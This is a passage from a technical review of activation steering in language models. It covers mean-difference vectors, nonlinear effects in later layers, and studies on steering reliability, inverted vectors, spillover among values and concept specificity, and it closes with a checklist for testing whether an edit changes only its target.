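| Dual steering | Computed for each text, in small steps | An accurate probe and the same split in every pair | Yes, for matched pairs |
| Conditional decoder | Computed from each vector | The rest of the content is independent of the concept | Only through counts of gender words |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Fixed vector | Diverse pairs with continuously varying changes | No |
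| Hierarchical sparse autoencoder | Fixed feature vectors, used only when the category feature is active | No guarantee for edits | No steering test |

The edit computed for each text must depend on the right quantity, which for "bird" is its current share of the animal probability. Dual steering uses this share because it recalculates the covariance matrix from the model's probabilities. The conditional decoder would have to learn this dependence from examples, and its training loss measures errors in the internal vector rather than changes in P(animal).

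Dual steering also requires the most computation of these edits at the final layer. Park and colleagues reduce it by using only the 20,000 most probable tokens and solving each step's equation approximately. For inner layers, Wang and colleagues run part of an 8-billion-parameter model a few hundred times per edit. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no computation, so it remains attractive if only the odds among animals matter. If their total probability matters too, the correction with v(animal) takes less computation than dual steering at the final layer, since it requires reasonably accurate vectors for both concepts but no covariance matrix.

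## Steering tests on model outputs: success, failure and side effects

Most researchers who steer language models add one fixed vector to an inner layer, whereas dual steering computes a new edit for each text. The theory of category trees doesn't cover fixed-vector edits, so we need experiments to find out what they do. These experiments usually measure whether the target concept became more common, but less often whether related concepts also changed.

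### The mean-difference test

The standard steering vector, v, is the average activation on texts that express a concept (the positive texts) minus the average on comparable texts that don't (the negative texts). Researchers usually compute this mean difference from activations at the last token, in one layer near the middle of the network.

The negative texts determine which concept the vector represents. If the positive texts are about birds and the negative texts are about animals in general, v is an inner-layer version of "bird" minus "animal". If the negative texts cover arbitrary topics, v is closer to the vector for "bird", and adding it should also promote "animal".

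The researcher then adds αv at the same layer while the model answers new questions, and repeats this for several strengths α. A negative α should suppress the concept. For questions with two possible answers, the researcher measures how much the difference between the two answers' scores changes. For open questions, a second language model usually rates the replies for the target concept and for fluency, because strong enough steering makes the text incoherent. Some studies also rate other concepts, which is necessary to detect off-target changes.

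### What later layers do to an added vector

Adding a vector at the final layer shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, but adding it at an inner layer is not guaranteed to do so. Each later layer computes an update from the current activation h and adds that update to h. The added vector is therefore carried forward to the output, but it also changes the updates that later layers compute.

Those updates are not linear, so the same vector can have an effect in one text and none in another. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, x − 1), where x is its input, and our vector raises x by 1. The output rises from 1 to 2 if x was 2, but stays at 0 if x was −1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size, so an added vector has roughly a tenth of the effect on an activation that is ten times as long. In attention layers, the edit can change which earlier words the model draws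 information from.

As a result, doubling α may not double the change in log-odds, and even a conditional edit loses its main advantage, because we can no longer predict the new share of birds from the old one.

### Which concepts respond to steering

The arithmetic should be more accurate when the inner activations already resemble those at the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) turns this idea into a test that requires no training. The test applies the model's output step directly to an inner activation, skipping the remaining layers, and checks whether the most probable token is the right answer. A concept's alignment with the output is the percentage of prompts for which that token is right, measured at the best layer.

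Billa built families of prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and about 88 prompts for each answer. The steering vector was the mean difference between the two groups. Billa added it to prompts from one group and measured how much the probability of the other group's answer rose. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between alignment and the largest rise was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Here are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

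| Answers | Alignment with the output | Largest rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plant / animal | 49% | 0.038 |
| Mammal / bird | 42% | 0.132 |
| Europe / Asia | 41% | 0.198 |
| Even / odd | 27% | 0.006 |
| Natural / artificial | 0% | 0.000 |

The high correlations partly reflect the many families with no alignment and no effect. Among the 12 families with an alignment above 10% in Gemma, the correlation was only 0.52, and it was 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B. In the larger Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, it remained at about 0.85. In small models, the measure is therefore better for identifying concepts that won't respond to steering than for ranking those that will. The correlation also depended on carefully matched prompts, since it was 0.18 and not statistically significant across less uniform families.

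The best layer for steering was often close to the output. Steering Gemma towards "Paris" at layer 22 of 26 made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same procedure at layer 13 had no effect. Yet a trained probe could classify the answers in five other families with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. Billa reports that steering at middle layers did work for another kind of behaviour, refusals, in a small Llama model.

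Billa also measured side effects, as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without steering on 50 unrelated prompts. The divergence was 0.010 for mammals and birds and 0.059 for continents. However, it correlated strongly with the length of the steering vector (rank correlation 0.96), so it mostly reflects the size of the edit. The change that matters most for a category tree also can't be measured on unrelated prompts. For mammals and birds, this is the change in the total probability of the two answers on the animal prompts, which the results do not include.

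### Unreliable and inverted vectors

Steering that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. By default, Braun built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Braun measured reliability partly by the share of questions on which steering moved the model away from the intended answer.

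Two properties of the training activations predicted reliability. The first was agreement in direction. Each training example gives its own difference vector, and steering was more reliable when these vectors had a high cosine with their average. The second was how well the positive and negative activations separated along the steering vector:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋)).

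If the two averages are 2 units apart and both variances are 1, d′ is 2 and the groups overlap little. If both variances are 16, d′ is 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily, so the difference between the averages describes few individual texts.

Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. This suggests that a behaviour need not have one correct steering direction, which makes the angle between two vectors from an inner layer harder to interpret. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

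In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found that some mean-difference vectors detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that gather information from earlier tokens, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. For each head that separated positive from negative texts well, they tested more than 40 steering strengths in both directions.

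Torop and colleagues found a head in Qwen that ranked a wealth-seeking text above a contrasting one 97% of the time. Yet the more of its vector they added, the less wealth-seeking the answers became. They selected three vectors with this kind of inversion for each combination of model and concept, 45 in total. Because they searched for the strongest cases, this total doesn't measure how common inversion is.

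A simple example shows how inversion is possible. Suppose a concept's score at the output is z − x, and in natural text z is always three times x. The score then equals 2x, so x detects the concept. But raising x alone lowers the score. The real mechanism is unknown, but Torop and colleagues found a sign of it in later layers. Adding an inverted vector usually moved later heads towards the activations they have when the concept is absent. The direction of this movement distinguished inverted from ordinary vectors with 81% accuracy, without any text being generated.

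They used this signal to correct an established method that steers many heads at once. Reversing the vectors that appeared to be inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 tests. For truthfulness in Gemma, the score was 0.71 without steering. The original method left the score at 0.71 when used to increase truthfulness and raised it to 0.75 when used to reduce truthfulness. With the reversals, the score rose to 0.82 when steering to increase truthfulness and fell to 0.65 when steering to reduce it.

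This matters for difference vectors because the theory of category trees assumes that one vector can both measure and change a concept. In an inner layer, the vector "bird" minus "animal" could perfectly separate texts about birds from texts about other animals, yet adding it could make the model mention birds less often, and only a steering test can rule this out.

### Spillover among four values

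A user may want to change one concept while leaving several related ones alone. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,255 climate change questions and four values an answer could emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations.

They computed a vector for each of four values in several ways and used a condition number to measure how much the four vectors overlap. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their dot products divided by the smallest. For vectors of length one, it is 1 if they are all at right angles and 13 if every pair has a cosine of 0.75, since the eigenvalues are then 3.25 and 0.25.

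For four values in Llama-3.1-8B, three methods based on contrasting activations, including the mean difference, gave condition numbers between 11.3 and 16.4 and cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. Linear probes for the same values gave a condition number of 1.75 and cosines below 0.20. The cosine between a value's probe and its mean-difference vector was at most 0.09. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the directions that detect a value differ from those that steer it.

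To reduce the overlap, they use a combination of all four vectors. If w lists how much of each value the user wants, the amounts of the vectors to add are

α = G⁻¹w.

The combined vector then has exactly the requested dot product with each original vector, including a dot product of zero with the vectors for values the user did not ask for.

With the squared lengths used earlier, 2 for "bird" and 1 for "animal", the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.71. If we ask for "bird" and no "animal", the same correction formula gives 1.41 × (v(bird) − v(animal)), which is the difference vector scaled up. As the barn example showed, adding the difference vector at the final layer can nearly halve P(animal), so removing the geometric overlap does not keep the other concept's output probability unchanged.

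The main steering test used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and 200 questions. A language model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and judged which emphasized a given value more. A result of 50% means no change on average.

| Vector added | Target value emphasised more | Other values emphasised more | Net effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
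| Mean difference, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |

The net effect is the second column minus the third, apart from rounding. It rose from 5.9 with the uncorrected vector to 14.0 with the corrected one, but about half of the corrected vector's net effect comes from suppressing the other values, which fell to 42.9%. Pan and colleagues present the rise as a reduction in spillover, but an isolated edit would keep the other values at 50%. The uncorrected vector came closer to that on average, at 49.4%, though the average could hide increases in some values and decreases in others. Suppressing the other values may still be what a user wants if an answer has room for only one emphasis.

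In one example, a model steered towards accuracy was asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. It based its argument on cost savings and property value. With the correction, it suggested measuring the insulation and photographing the walls, and a judge's rating of the answer's economic emphasis fell from 3 to 0 out of 5. We would also need the rating of the unsteered answer to call this an isolated edit.

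Pan and colleagues call the probe directions "causally inert", but this conflicts with their table, where the probes steer about as well as the uncorrected mean differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, where they measured the lower condition numbers, the correction raised the net effect of the mean difference only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. On the smaller model, an instruction in the prompt had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from 14.0.

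### Too many concepts for the dimensions

Some concept vectors must overlap if a model has more independent concepts than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three independent concepts, each of which flips the sign of one coordinate of a point in three-dimensional space. In three dimensions, their directions are at right angles. But if a model has only two dimensions to represent them, no inner product can put all three directions at right angles, because d dimensions have room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

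This rules out exact right angles for all causally separable concepts, but it doesn't imply large overlaps, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The argument therefore can't explain cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 among four values.

Gao and colleagues use overlap to explain why the same vector works on one text and fails on another. For each text, they take the difference between its current activation and one that would produce a fluent answer with the target concept, and treat this difference as the axis of a cylinder. The difference is the sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A steering vector computed from other texts will usually deviate from the axis. They hypothesize that deviations in some directions, called sensitive sectors, help activate the concept, while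 deviations in others delay or suppress it.

The axis alone is not enough to identify which sectors are sensitive. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could then be one unit of the third concept or one unit each of the first two.

The hypothesis was tested on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each text's own axis meant that the target concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. A second test compared pairs of texts for the same concept. If similar axes led to similar results, texts with similar difference vectors should have needed similar steering strengths. The correlation between these two similarities was −0.034, effectively zero.

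The first result supports a trade-off between effect and coherence. The second is weaker evidence for cylinders in particular, because noise in the measured strengths could also produce a correlation near zero. The second result doesn't contradict Braun's, because Braun compared whole datasets and found that some behaviours are more steerable than others, while Gao and colleagues tried to predict differences between texts for one behaviour.

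### How 95% of 512 concepts became steerable

Many steering failures occur because the researcher computed the vector from the wrong token. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) demonstrated this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, using 512 concepts from five classes: fears, moods, areas of expertise, famous or typical personalities, and places someone might love.

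The training texts asked for an opinion on statements such as "Life is what you make it". Half began with an instruction that activated the concept, such as telling the model to personify someone afraid of marriage. Each prompt ended with several formatting tokens, and the vector could come from any of them. For fears, mean-difference vectors from one of these tokens worked in 72.5% of tests, but vectors from each of the other three worked in less than 7%.

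Davarmanesh and colleagues automatically choose the token with the highest attention to the instruction at each layer, and steer at nearly all layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average success rate of mean-difference vectors to 74.4%, from 42.1% with the token used in earlier work. Replacing the mean difference with a trained method that also accounts for how strongly the instruction affected each prompt raised the rate to 94.8%.

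So many failures come from poor vectors, not just unavoidable overlap. But the scoring favours success, because the researchers asked five questions per concept, tried six to ten strengths for each, and kept the best result for each question. If ten attempts each had an independent 26% chance of passing, the best of them would pass 95% of the time. Attempts with similar strengths are not independent, though, and a wider range of strengths did not by itself improve the older vectors much. Still, the 94.8% success rate depends on choosing the best strength after seeing the answers. Keeping only the best result also hides the differences between texts that the cylindrical hypothesis tries to explain.

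The judge checked only for the target concept, so the benchmark can't show that a vector changed that concept alone. Its concepts do form a small tree, however. One vector for "behavioural economist", computed from a less suitable token, made Llama introduce itself as a cognitive psychologist, an expert in the wrong field. A success rate for the exact target would count this the same as a reply with no expert at all. Scoring "any expert" and "this expert" separately would show which level of the tree the vector had changed.

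### Are narrower concepts harder to steer?

If subcategories were generally harder to steer than categories, a difference vector might fail for that reason alone. AxBench, an earlier benchmark for comparing steering methods, can't directly test whether they are harder. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AxBench's concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and aren't arranged by specificity.

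Their own benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of specificity in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language. In sentiment, for example, level 1 is enthusiasm, level 2 is celebratory emphasis, and level 3 is the word "hooray". Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 70 training and 30 test questions per concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

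Averaging the published results over the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) gives these harmonic means:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often gets worse as concepts become more specific. With mean-difference vectors, however, performance does not decline from level 1 to level 2. It drops sharply only at level 3, where the target is a literal word or phrase.

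Levels 1 and 2 are the closer match to a category and its subcategory, since celebratory emphasis is one way to express enthusiasm. Level 3 is a different kind of task because a reply needs "hooray" only once, while a fixed vector pushes in the same direction at every token. That push may be too weak to produce the word, or strong enough to damage the rest of the reply. The results therefore don't show that "bird" is harder to steer than "animal".

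SteerEval also doesn't show how steering towards a narrower concept affects the broader one. When it steered towards celebratory emphasis, it rated the replies for that concept but not for enthusiasm as a whole. The benchmark already contains concepts at both levels, so a researcher could subtract a level 1 vector from a matching level 2 vector, steer with the difference, and rate the replies for both concepts.

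### What a test of isolation must measure

The successes above are evidence that a vector changes its target. To support the stronger claim that it changes only its target, a steering test needs the measurements from the earlier test for category trees: the broader concept's total and the target's share of it, text by text and at several strengths, compared with a random vector. It should also measure:

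- Other concepts close to the target, including its siblings and subcategories, as well as some independent ones. Unrelated prompts are not enough.
- Increases and decreases in these concepts separately, because both are off-target changes.
- How often steering moves the target the wrong way, at a strength chosen on separate texts.
- Fluency and instruction-following, since an incoherent reply may score low on every other concept simply because it says nothing clearly.
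- The same quantities for an instruction in the prompt, which shows whether steering has an advantage.
- The uncertainty of each off-target result, compared with a limit set in advance. With 200 yes-or-no judgments, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a test of that size could easily miss a real change of five points.
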